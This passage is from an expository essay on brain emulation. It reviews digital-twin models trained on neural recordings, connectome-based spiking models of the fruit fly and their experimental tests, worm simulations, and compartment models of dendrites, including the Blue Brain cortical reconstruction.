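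Suppose a surgeon swapped one of Alice's columns for a generic one, made by averaging many people's columns and attached to the same fibres. Probably neither Alice nor anyone else would notice, since people often survive far larger losses of cortex with most of their memories intact.

If the surgeon swapped every column, success would depend on which of Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria one applied. Generic columns might well produce the species-typical activity of criterion 3. Criterion 4 includes learning, so columns with fixed weights would fail it, but columns with a good learning rule might pass. Even the best generic columns would fail criterion 5, which requires most of Alice's own memories and skills, because the surgeon would have thrown away the synapses that held what she had learned. The long fibres between columns would still be Alice's and might preserve something of her temperament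 or talents, though the cells they used to reach would be gone.

One could instead give each module settings taken from Alice's own column. To preserve her memories, those settings would have to specify which synapses are strong, and the model would then need nearly as much data as a model of individual neurons. It could use much less only if brains stored memories so redundantly that the average strengths between small groups of cells were enough to recover them, as in Johansson and Lansner's network. That is possible, but minicolumns lack boundaries and neighbouring cells respond differently, which both count against it.

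### Models trained on recorded activity

Another way to avoid mapping synapses is to record a brain's activity and train an artificial neural network to predict it. People often call the result a digital twin. Some of these models predict single neurons and others predict whole patches of tissue, but none of the examples below uses a wiring diagram.

The most successful such model so far covers the mouse visual cortex. For *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang, Fahey and colleagues recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice watching videos. They trained the model's core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice. They then froze the core and fitted only the remaining parts to each new mouse. These parts account for the animal's view of the screen, its running and its pupil size, and convert the core's output into predicted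 activity for each recorded neuron.

The test was to predict responses to videos and artificial patterns that the model had not seen in training. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the correlation a perfect model could achieve given the noise, so a perfect score is 1. With less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse, the model's median score passed 0.65 on natural videos, while models trained on that mouse alone needed more than an hour of data to do the same. On drifting striped patches, a kind of stimulus absent from its training, it passed 0.55 with 16 minutes of data. The square of the score is roughly the share of predictable variation that the model captures, about 42% at 0.65.

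The frozen core gives some support to the idea of a generic module, because most of the model that predicted one mouse's visual responses came from other mice, and fairly little had to be specific to that mouse. But one would most expect mice to be alike in early vision, and the test did not involve any mouse's memories.

Predicting a whole brain is harder. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) recorded 71,721 neurons in a six-day-old zebrafish for about two hours, while it responded to nine kinds of visual scene. Models are given a few seconds or a few minutes of activity and predict the next 30 seconds. They are scored by mean absolute error, the average gap between each neuron's predicted and actual activity. Most models beat simple baselines, but not always by much. One baseline repeats each neuron's average response to the same stimulus. When models had only a few seconds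 of context and predicted 30 seconds ahead, 53 of 120 runs beat it.

Two of the other findings matter more for emulation. Models that predict each neuron only from its own past did about as well as similar models that could also use the activity of other neurons. The simpler models don't represent how neurons affect one another, which an emulation has to copy. Errors also tended to be larger in the pallium, which probably plays a role in learning and memory. Nobody knows how low the error could go, because some of the brain's activity is random. Lueckmann and colleagues are also mapping the synapses of the same fish, so researchers will eventually be able to measure how much knowing the wiring improves the predictions.

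Stanford University announced the most ambitious human project on 2 November 2026. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. A scanner will map blood flow at a resolution of about a millimetre, and a wearable helmet will record magnetic fields at a resolution of about a millisecond. According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), the team plans to test the model on conditions left out of its training and on other groups' data, and to compare it with simpler models. The model has no test score yet. Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026) reports that on 11 November the team was still waiting for ethical approval to recruit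 participants.

The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute also proposes a "super-resolution" hypothesis, that a model made to match behaviour, scans detailed in space and scans detailed in time might predict brain activity more finely than either scanner can measure, perhaps as finely as electrodes inside the brain. This could work where fine activity can be predicted from coarse activity. It is unlikely to recover individual memories, for the same reason that a rate model cannot distinguish Alice from Bob. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, and many different arrangements of their synapses would give the scanners nearly the same signal.

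### What a simulation of a brain is good for

These models are simulations, because the parts of the network that produce the prediction do not correspond to neurons and synapses in the animal. A model of brain regions could in principle be an emulation at its own coarse level, if its regions affected one another by the same rule as the real ones. Predicting undisturbed activity cannot establish that the rule is the same, because two regions may be active together only because a third drives both. Researchers would have to disturb one region in a living brain and check whether the others respond as the model predicts.

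Adeli (2026), in *Noema*, takes a step in this direction with a model trained on human brain scans. It can change the predicted activity of one visual region and calculate how the others would respond. Its results matched the correlations between regions across repeated viewings of the same image more closely than a simpler model's did. But those correlations came from undisturbed brains, so the comparison does not show what a real disturbance would do.

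Neuroscientists disagree about how much such models can explain. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes an exchange between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault over whether predicting brain activity helps to explain it, and whether an explanation also requires a model of the body. A simulation can be useful even if these questions remain open. Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, compares the mouse model to a flight simulator, because scientists can try experiments on it before doing them on animals. Researchers can also use it to study a mouse's visual responses after they have cut up the brain to map its wiring. Daniel Yamins, a member of the Stanford team, hopes that a human model will help doctors find where to stimulate a brain to move it from a diseased state to a healthy one. Such a model would need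 to predict correctly how the brain responds to disturbances, but it wouldn't need to contain anyone's memories.

Such models could also help people trying to build emulations. Wang and colleagues found that their model's description of how a neuron responds could predict its anatomical type, and related studies used the model to predict the shapes of dendrites and which neurons connect. Building an upload requires the opposite inference, from the structure in a scan to how each cell behaves. To learn it, researchers would need data on both structure and behavior for large sets of neurons.

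## Spiking neurons wired from a map of the brain

A model that keeps every neuron separate can represent the difference between Alice's synapses and Bob's, which a model that averages over populations of neurons cannot. The simplest such model treats each cell as a point neuron and takes the connections from a connectome. This is roughly level 4 of Fiala's ladder, and the coarsest level that Zanichelli and colleagues would accept as an emulation. Researchers can now compare such models with living fruit flies, one neuron at a time.

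### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The usual point neuron at this level is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It integrates, or adds up, its inputs and fires a spike when its voltage reaches a threshold. It is leaky because the voltage drifts back towards its resting value when the input stops. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used this version to model a fly's brain:

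T · dv_i/dt = g_i − (v_i − V_rest)

τ · dg_i/dt = −g_i

Here v_i is the voltage of neuron i, and V_rest is its resting voltage. The input g_i, also in millivolts, is the combined effect of recent spikes from other neurons. It raises the voltage, or lowers it if negative, while the leak term −(v_i − V_rest) pulls the voltage back towards rest. The membrane time constant T is the membrane's resistance multiplied by its capacitance, and it sets how quickly the voltage responds. The input fades with time constant τ.

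When neuron j fires, g_i jumps after a short delay by w_ji = ±n_ji · W. Here n_ji is the number of synapses from j to i, and W is the strength of each synapse. The sign is positive if j excites other neurons and negative if it inhibits them. When v_i reaches the threshold, neuron i fires, its voltage returns to rest, and further input has no effect on it for a brief refractory period.

In the fly model the resting voltage is −52 millivolts and the threshold is −45, so a neuron's voltage must rise 7 millivolts for it to fire. T is 20 milliseconds, τ is 5 milliseconds and W is 0.275 millivolts. Suppose a neuron at rest receives one spike through 100 excitatory synapses. Its input g jumps to 27.5 millivolts but decays before the voltage can rise that far. Solving the two equations gives a voltage of (27.5/3) · (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5)) above rest, t milliseconds after the input arrives. This peaks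 at about 4.3 millivolts after 9 milliseconds, so the neuron reaches −47.7 millivolts and returns to rest without firing.

If two such spikes arrive together, g jumps to 55 millivolts and the neuron crosses its threshold after about 4.3 milliseconds. It takes about 162 synapses active at once to make a resting neuron fire. A single upstream neuron with 100 synapses can also make it fire by spiking repeatedly, because the average g exceeds 7 millivolts when the upstream neuron spikes more than about 51 times per second.

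### What the map leaves out

The connectome supplies n_ji for every pair of neurons but very little else in these equations. A modeller must get synaptic strengths, delays and each cell's electrical properties elsewhere. The images used to make the fly map also don't show gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells. Even the plus and minus signs are inferred from each neuron's transmitter, which software predicts from the appearance of the neuron's synapses.

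Shiu and colleagues filled these gaps as simply as they could. They started from FlyWire, a connectome of an adult female fly's brain, and modelled 127,400 neurons with about 50 million synapses. In the model, neurons that mainly release GABA or glutamate inhibit their targets, and all other neurons excite theirs.

| What the model needs | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses between two neurons | Different for each pair | FlyWire connectome |
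| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits | One sign per neuron | Software predictions from images |
| Strength of one synapse | 0.275 mV | Fitted |
| Resting voltage and threshold | −52 mV and −45 mV | Earlier fly studies |
| Membrane time constant | 20 ms | Earlier fly studies |
| Fading time of synaptic input | 5 ms | Earlier fly studies |
| Delay and refractory period | 1.8 ms and 2.2 ms | Earlier fly studies |
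| Spontaneous firing | None | Assumed |
| Gap junctions, neuromodulation, learning | Left out | |

Every neuron in the model has the same electrical properties, so the neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit others. The model therefore probably falls short of Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard for an emulation, which asks for a diversity of cell types. But the uniformity makes it a useful experiment, because whatever the model gets right must come mostly from the wiring.

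### Feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube-like mouthpart it eats with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. Shiu and colleagues set the model's only fitted constant, W, so that MN9 fired at about 80% of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing neurons were made to fire at 100 spikes per second. MN9's response to sugar is therefore partly built into the model, but the identity of the neurons linking the sugar-sensing neurons to MN9 is not.

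Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make the proboscis extend. In the model, all ten responded to sugar, and eight activated MN9 when stimulated. These results depended on the wiring. With the real connection weights, the sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every simulation, but with randomly shuffled weights, they activated it in only 1 of 100 simulations.

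The largest test covered 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region. The team activated each type in the model and then in living flies, which they had genetically modified so that light would switch on the chosen cells. The model predicted that 11 types would drive MN9, and 10 of these made flies lift the proboscis. So did 4 of the 95 types that the model predicted would not drive MN9. The model was thus right about 101 of the 106 types, although always predicting no movement would have been right about 92.

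Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91% agreed with experiment. The figure falls to 84% without the test of 106 types, where "no" was usually the right answer.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that the Ir94e taste neurons attracted flies to weak salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, but not when the fly tasted strong sugar. Both predictions held in living flies.

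Grooming gave a more independent test, because the team had not used it to set W. Touch-sensitive neurons in a fly's antennae make it brush the antennae with its forelegs when something disturbs them. Activating 147 of these neurons in the model also activated all four types of brain neuron that earlier work had linked to grooming. Two groups of touch neurons connect directly to one of these four types, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate this type, although one would expect both to do so from the synapse counts alone. Recordings from living flies confirmed the prediction. In the model, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect.

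The strength of a synapse mattered less than its sign. With the sensory input adjusted to compensate, 88% of the predictions were correct when the team raised W by 30%, and 85% were correct when it lowered W by 30%. When the team assumed that glutamate excites neurons, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false alarm rate in the test of 106 types rose from 1% to 16%.

Two of the model's failures probably come from biology it leaves out. Activating a neuron called Phantom moves the proboscis in living flies but not in the model. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, and probably works by releasing the cells that this second neuron suppresses. That can't happen in the model, where no neuron fires spontaneously and so the second neuron isn't suppressing anything to begin with. The model also fails to reproduce the effect of a neuron called Usnea, which seems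 to act through a neuropeptide, a type of signalling molecule that the model lacks. Shiu and colleagues expect poor results wherever neuromodulation or constant background inhibition is important, and they do not trust the model's absolute firing rates.

These tests cover two short paths from sense organ towards movement, in simulations lasting one second each. Success in them may reveal little about the rest of the brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil et al., 2024) found that small, independent groups of neurons best describe the fly brain's dynamics, and that stimulating one group has little effect on neurons outside it. If living brains behave this way, a model could get feeding and grooming right but navigation or courtship badly wrong.

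### Letting a task fill in the gaps

A modeller can search for neuron properties that make the circuit do its job, rather than giving every neuron the same ones. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) does this for the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, arranged in 721 columns that each repeat the same small circuit. The neurons are points, but they do not spike, because many cells in early fly vision signal with graded voltages.

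The unknown values were a time constant and a resting voltage for each type of cell, and a synaptic strength for each pair of connected types. Ten synapses between two neurons counted for twice as much as five between two others of the same types. Because cells of the same type shared these values, there were only 734 unknowns. Without the connectome, the team would have had to estimate well over a million.

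They then fed film clips to the model's light-sensing cells and trained it to estimate the speed and direction of motion at each point in the picture. A second, smaller network computed the estimate from the neurons' activity at a single instant. Detecting motion requires comparing different moments, so the modelled circuit had to make the comparison. An algorithm repeatedly calculated how a small change in each unknown would affect the error, and adjusted all the unknowns to reduce it. The training used no recordings from living neurons.

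The team trained 50 versions of the model and compared them with the results of 26 published studies. Neuroscientists already knew which of 32 cell types respond more to light and which to dark, and the models' median response was correct for all 32. The models also predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion, with T4 responding to moving bright edges and T5 to dark ones.

Accurate predictions required both the detailed wiring and training on the task. Models with the full connectome but random values for the unknowns got most preferences for light or dark right, but predicted direction poorly. Models trained on the task did badly when they included only which types of cell connect, without the wiring between individual neurons.

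Training did not always find the brain's own solution. Living cells of one subtype, T4c, respond to upward motion. In some of the 50 versions of the model, the simulated T4c cells did too, but in others they preferred downward motion or had no preference. The average task errors of these three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so versions with the direction backwards performed the task almost as well as those that had it right. This parameter degeneracy makes emulation hard to verify. But a little extra data helped a great deal. Selecting only the versions in which T4c preferred upward motion also picked out those with the correct responses in two of the cells that feed into it.

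The method needs a task that modellers can write down and score, such as motion detection. Most of what a person's brain has learned doesn't fit that description. To use this kind of training to recover the settings that hold Alice's childhood memories, modellers would already have to know what she remembers.

### Giving the fly a body

FlyWire maps only the brain, so it leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs and wings. Shiu and colleagues could follow the feeding circuit to a motor neuron because the motor neurons for the proboscis are in the brain, but they could follow the grooming circuit only as far as the neurons that carry commands to the cord.

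The 2025 preprint *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues) closed this gap with a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with the neck connection between them intact. The team sorted the neurons into 11,691 types. The final version, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, came out in *Cell* in September 2026. Mineault calls the nerve cord a potential game changer because modellers can now connect the simulated brain to a simulated body through the fly's own wiring.

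The map includes nearly all of the brain's neurons but is missing many of their connections. Of the nuclei that the software identified as neuronal, 98.9% are in a neuron that people have checked. But only 40.1% of the detected synaptic connections have a checked neuron at both ends, so a model built from the checked neurons would be missing more than half of the detected connections. A single constant like W can compensate if the losses are spread evenly across the brain, but not if some cell types lose far more connections than others.

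Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, had already connected a fly model to a virtual body, without including the nerve cord. Andregg (2026) announced the result on 8 March in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* and claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the fly. The number appears to come from the 164 predictions above, which concern the effects of particular neurons in a model without a body. They do not measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

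Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained the method in detail and was much more cautious. In the video, a virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom when imaginary dust collects on it, and then eats. The program runs in a loop:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as contact with sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons.
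2. The integrate-and-fire model of the brain runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons. Two of them control turning, another sets forward speed, others start grooming, and MN9 starts feeding.
4. Controllers turn these signals into joint movements, and the body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

The walking controllers had learned to imitate real flies before they were connected to the brain model. The team compares its method to predicting a car's motion from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. More than 1,000 neurons carry signals from a fly's brain to its nerve cord, but the program uses only a few, and the team chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The virtual fly's visual system is based on the model by Lappalainen and colleagues, but the team calls it somewhat "decorative"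 because it barely influences what the fly does.

This arrangement makes it hard to tell how much the connectome contributes. Bing Wen Brunton's team illustrated this by connecting a model of the worm's connectome to a fly's body. They trained an artificial network to translate the output of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs, and the hybrid walked. According to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga thinks any random network connected to the fly body this way might produce walking. Shiu largely accepted the criticism, saying that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy".

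The hybrid is strong evidence that we can't judge a brain model by whether its fly walks. It has less bearing on how Eon's fly chooses between walking, grooming and eating, since that choice does pass through circuits that Shiu and colleagues tested in living flies. Eon could find out how much the wiring matters by shuffling the model's connections, as Shiu and colleagues did, and checking whether the fly still stops to groom and finds its food.

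The same problem affects the Beat Saber and Doom demonstrations of September 2026, many of which relied on a trained controller. Almost any large network turns its inputs into thousands of varied signals, and the controller can learn which combinations win the game, so the wiring contributes little to the performance. Other projects trained through the connectome itself, with much the same result. Mineault says getting an intact connectome to run the whole way from sensation to movement is still a research problem.

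A brain attached to ready-made controllers may also leave out much of how a fly controls its body. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps the brain and nerve cord of another fly. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that the map challenges the idea of centralised control, because many local circuits coordinate behaviour together. In a living fly, such circuits in the cord probably do some of the work that Eon's controllers do by imitation.

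### The worm

Four decades after biologists mapped the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, nobody has faithfully emulated the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues give several reasons. The original map combined sections from several worms, and later maps show that as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. Most of the neurons probably don't spike, so the integrate-and-fire equation suits them poorly. Electrical recordings exist for only a small part of the nervous system. The neurons also influence one another through signals that bypass synapses.

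OpenWorm, an open-science project that volunteers and researchers launched in 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal, from the ion channels in its cells to its crawling body. Its software lets modellers choose between simple integrate-and-fire neurons and detailed ones with many compartments. Few measurements of the worm's ion channels existed, so the project borrowed values from related channels in other species. By 2018 the simulated worm could crawl in a basic way, but signals passed only from the neurons to the body, so it could not respond to what it touched or smelled. Following chemicals, seeking a preferred temperature and learning were still goals.

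BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, built on OpenWorm's cell and body models and added feedback between the worm and its surroundings. The simulated worm senses a chemical, moves towards it in a realistic zigzag, and senses the resulting change. Its 136 model neurons are much more detailed than point neurons, with compartments less than 2 micrometres long and 14 types of ion channel. The team checked single-cell models against electrical recordings for five representative neurons and assigned parameter values to the others by grouping cells with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity patterns resembled those recorded in living worms.

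The model leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and reproduces only one behaviour, zigzag movement towards a chemical. It has far more detail per neuron than Shiu's fly model, but most of that detail comes from fitting and analogy with other cells. The slow progress in modelling the worm therefore suggests that a wiring diagram does not determine the rest of the model, even for a tiny nervous system. It is poor evidence that point neurons are too coarse, since a more detailed model also lacked measurements.

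The fly results also don't show that flies are closer to emulation than worms, because fly and worm models have been judged by different tests. Shiu and colleagues asked whether particular neurons take part in two simple behaviours, and they could use genetic tools to check the answers one cell type at a time. Critics judge worm models by whether they behave like a worm, and no fly model would pass the equivalent test.

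### From flies to mammals

Andregg finds the fly results encouraging for full emulation, because they suggest that the wiring holds much of the information and the neuron model matters less. This is fair for feeding and grooming, which are reflex-like behaviours that every fly performs in much the same way, so evolution has probably built most of the settings into the wiring. Mineault contrasts this with mammalian cortex, where learning accounts for much of what a circuit does.

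Fly researchers can pool data from different animals. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of the male's neurons to a cell type in earlier maps of other flies. This similarity between flies let Shiu and colleagues build a model from one fly's brain and test it on many others. A circuit that holds one mouse's memories has no exact counterpart in another mouse, so researchers would have to record from, test and then scan the same animal.

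A map at this level of detail can contain what an individual has learned if learning changes the strengths of synapses and a scan can measure those strengths. Shiu and colleagues estimated strength by counting synapses, which worked for circuits that barely depend on experience. If learning strengthens existing synapses without adding new ones, the count would stay the same and the model would miss the change. A connectome that is perfect by the usual definition could then still leave out most of a person's memories.

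Some of Lappalainen and colleagues' findings are encouraging for larger brains. They built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then trained new networks on the same task, copying only which units were connected. When 10% of the possible connections existed, the activity of units in the copies had a median correlation of 0.85 with the originals. At 80%, it fell to 0.38. Brains are sparsely connected, so their wiring should rule out many wrong models. When the copies also used rough estimates of connection strength, the correlation stayed above 0.9 however dense the network was.

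But those networks were small, and the team knew exactly what task they performed. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) argue in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* that even the best available data on connections leave models of realistic spiking networks underconstrained. Modellers then have to search within the uncertainty in the data for settings that produce realistic activity, and several quite different settings may do so, as the T4c cells showed.

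Nobody can yet repeat the fly experiment in a mammal. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped at this resolution is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it contains nearly as many neurons as the fly model (about 120,000) and roughly ten times as many synapses, but people have checked only a small fraction of the cells. Many of its inputs come from outside the cube, so a modeller cannot follow a signal through it from the eye to a muscle. Innate mammalian circuits, such as those for breathing or swallowing, are the most likely to work when modelled as point neurons with uniform settings, but an upload would need much more than those.

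## Compartment models of single neurons

A point neuron adds up its inputs regardless of where they arrive. In a real neuron, thousands of synapses lie along branching dendrites, and their signals weaken on the way to the cell body. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) cites recordings from adult rats in which a synaptic signal shrinks to 37% of its size with every 273 micrometres it travels along the main upper dendrite. At that rate, a signal that starts 500 micrometres from the cell body arrives with about 16% of its original strength.

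A point-neuron model can account for the weaker effect of distant synapses by giving them smaller weights. The neuron's shape becomes a problem when a synapse's effect depends on the activity of neighbouring synapses, because no fixed weight is then correct. Modellers represent these interactions by dividing the neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels. This is the usual approach at level 5 of Fiala's ladder.

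### The Hodgkin-Huxley equation

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the standard equation for a patch of membrane in 1952, after experiments on the giant axon of the squid. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, calculating a single spike then took eight hours on a hand-cranked calculator. The equation treats the membrane as a capacitor, which stores charge, and the ion channels as variable resistors:

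C · dV/dt = −g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L) + I

V is the voltage across the membrane, C is the capacitance, and I is current from synapses or an electrode. The first term on the right is the sodium current. g_Na is the conductance with every sodium channel open, and E_Na, about +50 millivolts, is the voltage at which the net flow of sodium is zero. The second term is the potassium current, which pulls the voltage down because E_K lies below the resting voltage. The third is a small leak through channels that are always open.

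The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe gates in the channels. A sodium channel behaves as if it had three m gates and one h gate and conducted only when all four were open, so m³h is the fraction of sodium channels that conduct. Each gate moves towards a value that depends on the voltage, at a speed that also depends on the voltage:

dm/dt = (m_∞(V) − m) / τ_m(V)

These rules produce a spike. When input raises the voltage, the m gates open quickly, sodium flows in, and the voltage rises further, which opens more gates. If m goes from 0.05 to 0.9, m³ grows nearly 6,000-fold. The h and n gates respond more slowly. The h gates close, which stops the sodium, and the n gates open, which lets potassium out until the voltage falls again. The leaky integrate-and-fire model replaces this sequence with a threshold and a reset.

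That replacement loses some firing patterns, but modellers can recover many of them with little computation. Eugene Izhikevich reduced the Hodgkin-Huxley equations to a model with two variables. According to figures that Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, it can show at least as many features of real firing as the full equations, with about a hundredth of the computation. Neither model represents the neuron's shape, because both assume that the voltage is the same everywhere in the region they describe.

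### Turning a dendrite into compartments

That assumption is reasonable for a short enough piece of dendrite. The modeller therefore cuts the neuron into short cylinders and writes one equation for each. For compartment k:

C_k · dV_k/dt = −I_k + S_k + Σ_j g_kj (V_j − V_k)

I_k is the total current leaving through the compartment's ion channels, given by the Hodgkin-Huxley terms, and S_k is the current entering through its synapses. The sum is the total current arriving from the neighbouring compartments j, with current flowing from higher voltage to lower. Between two cylinders of diameter d whose centres are a distance ℓ apart, the coupling g_kj is πd²/(4R_Aℓ), where R_A is the resistivity of the cell's interior. Halving the diameter cuts the coupling to a quarter, so thin branches are more electrically isolated than thick ones.

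Each compartment on an unbranched stretch has two neighbours. A compartment at a fork has three, which adds a term to its equation. *File Formats*, in the documentation for the neuron simulator Neulite, gives a small example file. Each line lists a compartment's number, type, position and radius, and its parent's number. Compartments 0 and 1 form the cell body, 2 and 3 the axon, and 4 the start of a dendrite. Compartment 1 is the parent of 2 and 4, so it exchanges current with 0, 2 and 4. A few thousand such lines can describe a whole branching neuron.

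The maximum length of the cylinders depends on the length constant λ = √((d/4) · R_M/R_A), which is the distance over which a steady voltage falls to 37% of its initial value in a dendrite without active channels. R_M is the resistance of a unit area of membrane. Modellers usually make compartments a twentieth to a tenth of λ long. Sandberg and Bostrom give typical values of 2 to 5 millimetres for λ, but dendrites branch so often that compartments must be as short as about 10 micrometres. They assume 10,000 compartments per neuron, or 10¹⁵ for a human brain, and estimate that running such a model would take about 10²² FLOPS.

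### Evidence that dendrites compute

Whether an emulation needs all these compartments depends on how much the dendrites do besides delivering signals. Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal Neuron as Two-Layer Neural Network*, studied a detailed compartment model of a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory cell type of the cortex and hippocampus. They activated dozens of synapses in different arrangements and found that a short formula predicted the cell's firing rate:

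rate = F(Σ_b a_b · s(n_b))

Here n_b is the input to branch b, s is an S-shaped function, a_b is the branch's weight and F converts the total into a firing rate. Each thin branch acts like a small neuron, and the cell body adds up the branches' outputs. If a branch responds weakly to five active synapses but strongly to ten, ten active synapses on one branch have more effect than five on each of two branches. The formula predicts average firing rates but not the timing of spikes.

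*Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon and colleagues, 2020) reports recordings from dendrites in slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients. Some dendrites produced calcium spikes that were largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them, and smaller when it was stronger. A dendrite like this could respond to input A alone or input B alone but not to both together, which is the logical function called "exclusive or".

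No single point neuron can compute exclusive or. Let the inputs have weights a and b, and let the neuron fire when their sum exceeds a threshold θ, which cannot be negative if the neuron is silent without input. The neuron must fire for each input alone, so a > θ and b > θ. But then a + b > 2θ ≥ θ, so it also fires for both together. A few point neurons connected in two layers can compute exclusive or, so the finding only counts against modeling each cell as a single point neuron. Gidon and colleagues demonstrated the computation in a model based on their recordings, and it is unknown how much a living brain relies on it.

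### How large a network can imitate one neuron?

Beniaguev, Segev and London measured what dendrites add by looking for an artificial network that could imitate a neuron (*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, 2020; final version 2021). As a check, they began with an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A network with a single hidden unit predicted the neuron's spikes almost perfectly from the previous 80 milliseconds of input.

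They then turned to a compartment model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with 12 kinds of ion channel in each dendritic compartment and synapses all over the dendrites. They fed it random patterns of input spikes and trained networks to predict, for each millisecond, the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell fired. A good match required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. On new inputs, this network explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, it rated a spike as more likely in the correct one about 99% of the time. *In the Spotlight*, from the team's own institute, the Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences, puts the cell's equivalent at 600 to 900 artificial point neurons.

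Most of this depth came from NMDA receptors. An NMDA receptor passes much more current if the membrane around it is already excited, so each synapse's effect depends on its neighbours. In the model, its current also took about 70 milliseconds to fade, compared with 3 for AMPA receptors. When the team removed the NMDA receptors' contribution, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did just as well.

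Enthusiasts and sceptics of emulation can both cite this result. It implies that a single point neuron is a poor substitute for a cortical cell, at least if living brains use these capabilities. It also implies that a modeller could replace the compartments with the artificial network, which ran several orders of magnitude faster than the model it imitated. As with a module that replaces a column, only the replacement's output affects the rest of the brain.

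Beniaguev and colleagues point out that the seven layers are an upper bound, since their search may have missed a smaller network. *The ELM Neuron* (Spieler and colleagues, 2023) describes a smaller model with slowly fading memory units, which matched the same cell with about 8,000 adjustable parameters, where the earlier network had millions. Human cells may need a larger model, since a December 2024 preprint by Aizenbud and colleagues, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, applied a similar method to human and rat pyramidal neurons and found the human ones harder to imitate.

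The match is less exact than the scores suggest, because neurons are silent most of the time. In the check with the integrate-and-fire neuron, which fired about twice a second, the team chose a threshold that produced false alarms in 0.2% of milliseconds, which is also about two a second. Many of these were probably within a few milliseconds of a real spike, but nobody has shown that a brain built from such imitations would behave properly. The network also imitated a compartment model rather than a living cell, so it inherited whatever that model got wrong about the cell.

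The network imitates a cell of one particular shape, but every neuron in a person's brain has a different shape. A builder would need a general network that takes the shape as an input, or would have to sort cells into types and accept the resulting error. Learning is easier to accommodate in principle. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that experience changes only the first layer, which receives input from the synapses, while the deeper layers stay fixed because they represent the cell's electrical properties. If so, cells could share the deeper layers, and the scan would supply the strength and position of each synapse.

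By the definitions used for whole brains, such a model would simulate each neuron but emulate the network of neurons. That is enough if scale separation holds at the surface of the cell. It fails if the model has to reflect a change inside the cell that it has no way to represent, such as a drug blocking one type of channel.

### The Blue Brain reconstruction

Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project in Lausanne used compartment models to reconstruct 0.29 cubic millimetres of cortex from a two-week-old rat, in the region that senses touch on the hind limb. The model had about 31,000 neurons of 207 types and about 37 million synapses. The team had recorded from more than 14,000 cells in brain slices and traced the shapes of 1,009. It varied the branch angles and lengths of those shapes to produce enough distinct neurons.

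Nobody had a connectome of this tissue, so the team inferred one. Software placed the neurons in the volume and found about 640 million points where an axon passed close enough to a dendrite to form a synapse. It then removed about 94% of them by deleting some at random, then deleting connections with too few contacts, and then thinning the remaining connections until the density of synapses matched measurements. The remaining 37 million synapses were only a fifth of the total the team predicted for the tissue. The rest come from neurons outside the reconstructed volume.

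The team placed 13 classes of ion channel along each neuron and searched for channel densities that reproduced features of recorded spikes, such as their height and frequency. Most types of connection had not been measured, so the team used general rules to fill in their behaviour. They also multiplied published values for synaptic conductance by about three for excitatory connections and two for inhibitory ones, because the original values gave responses that were too small.

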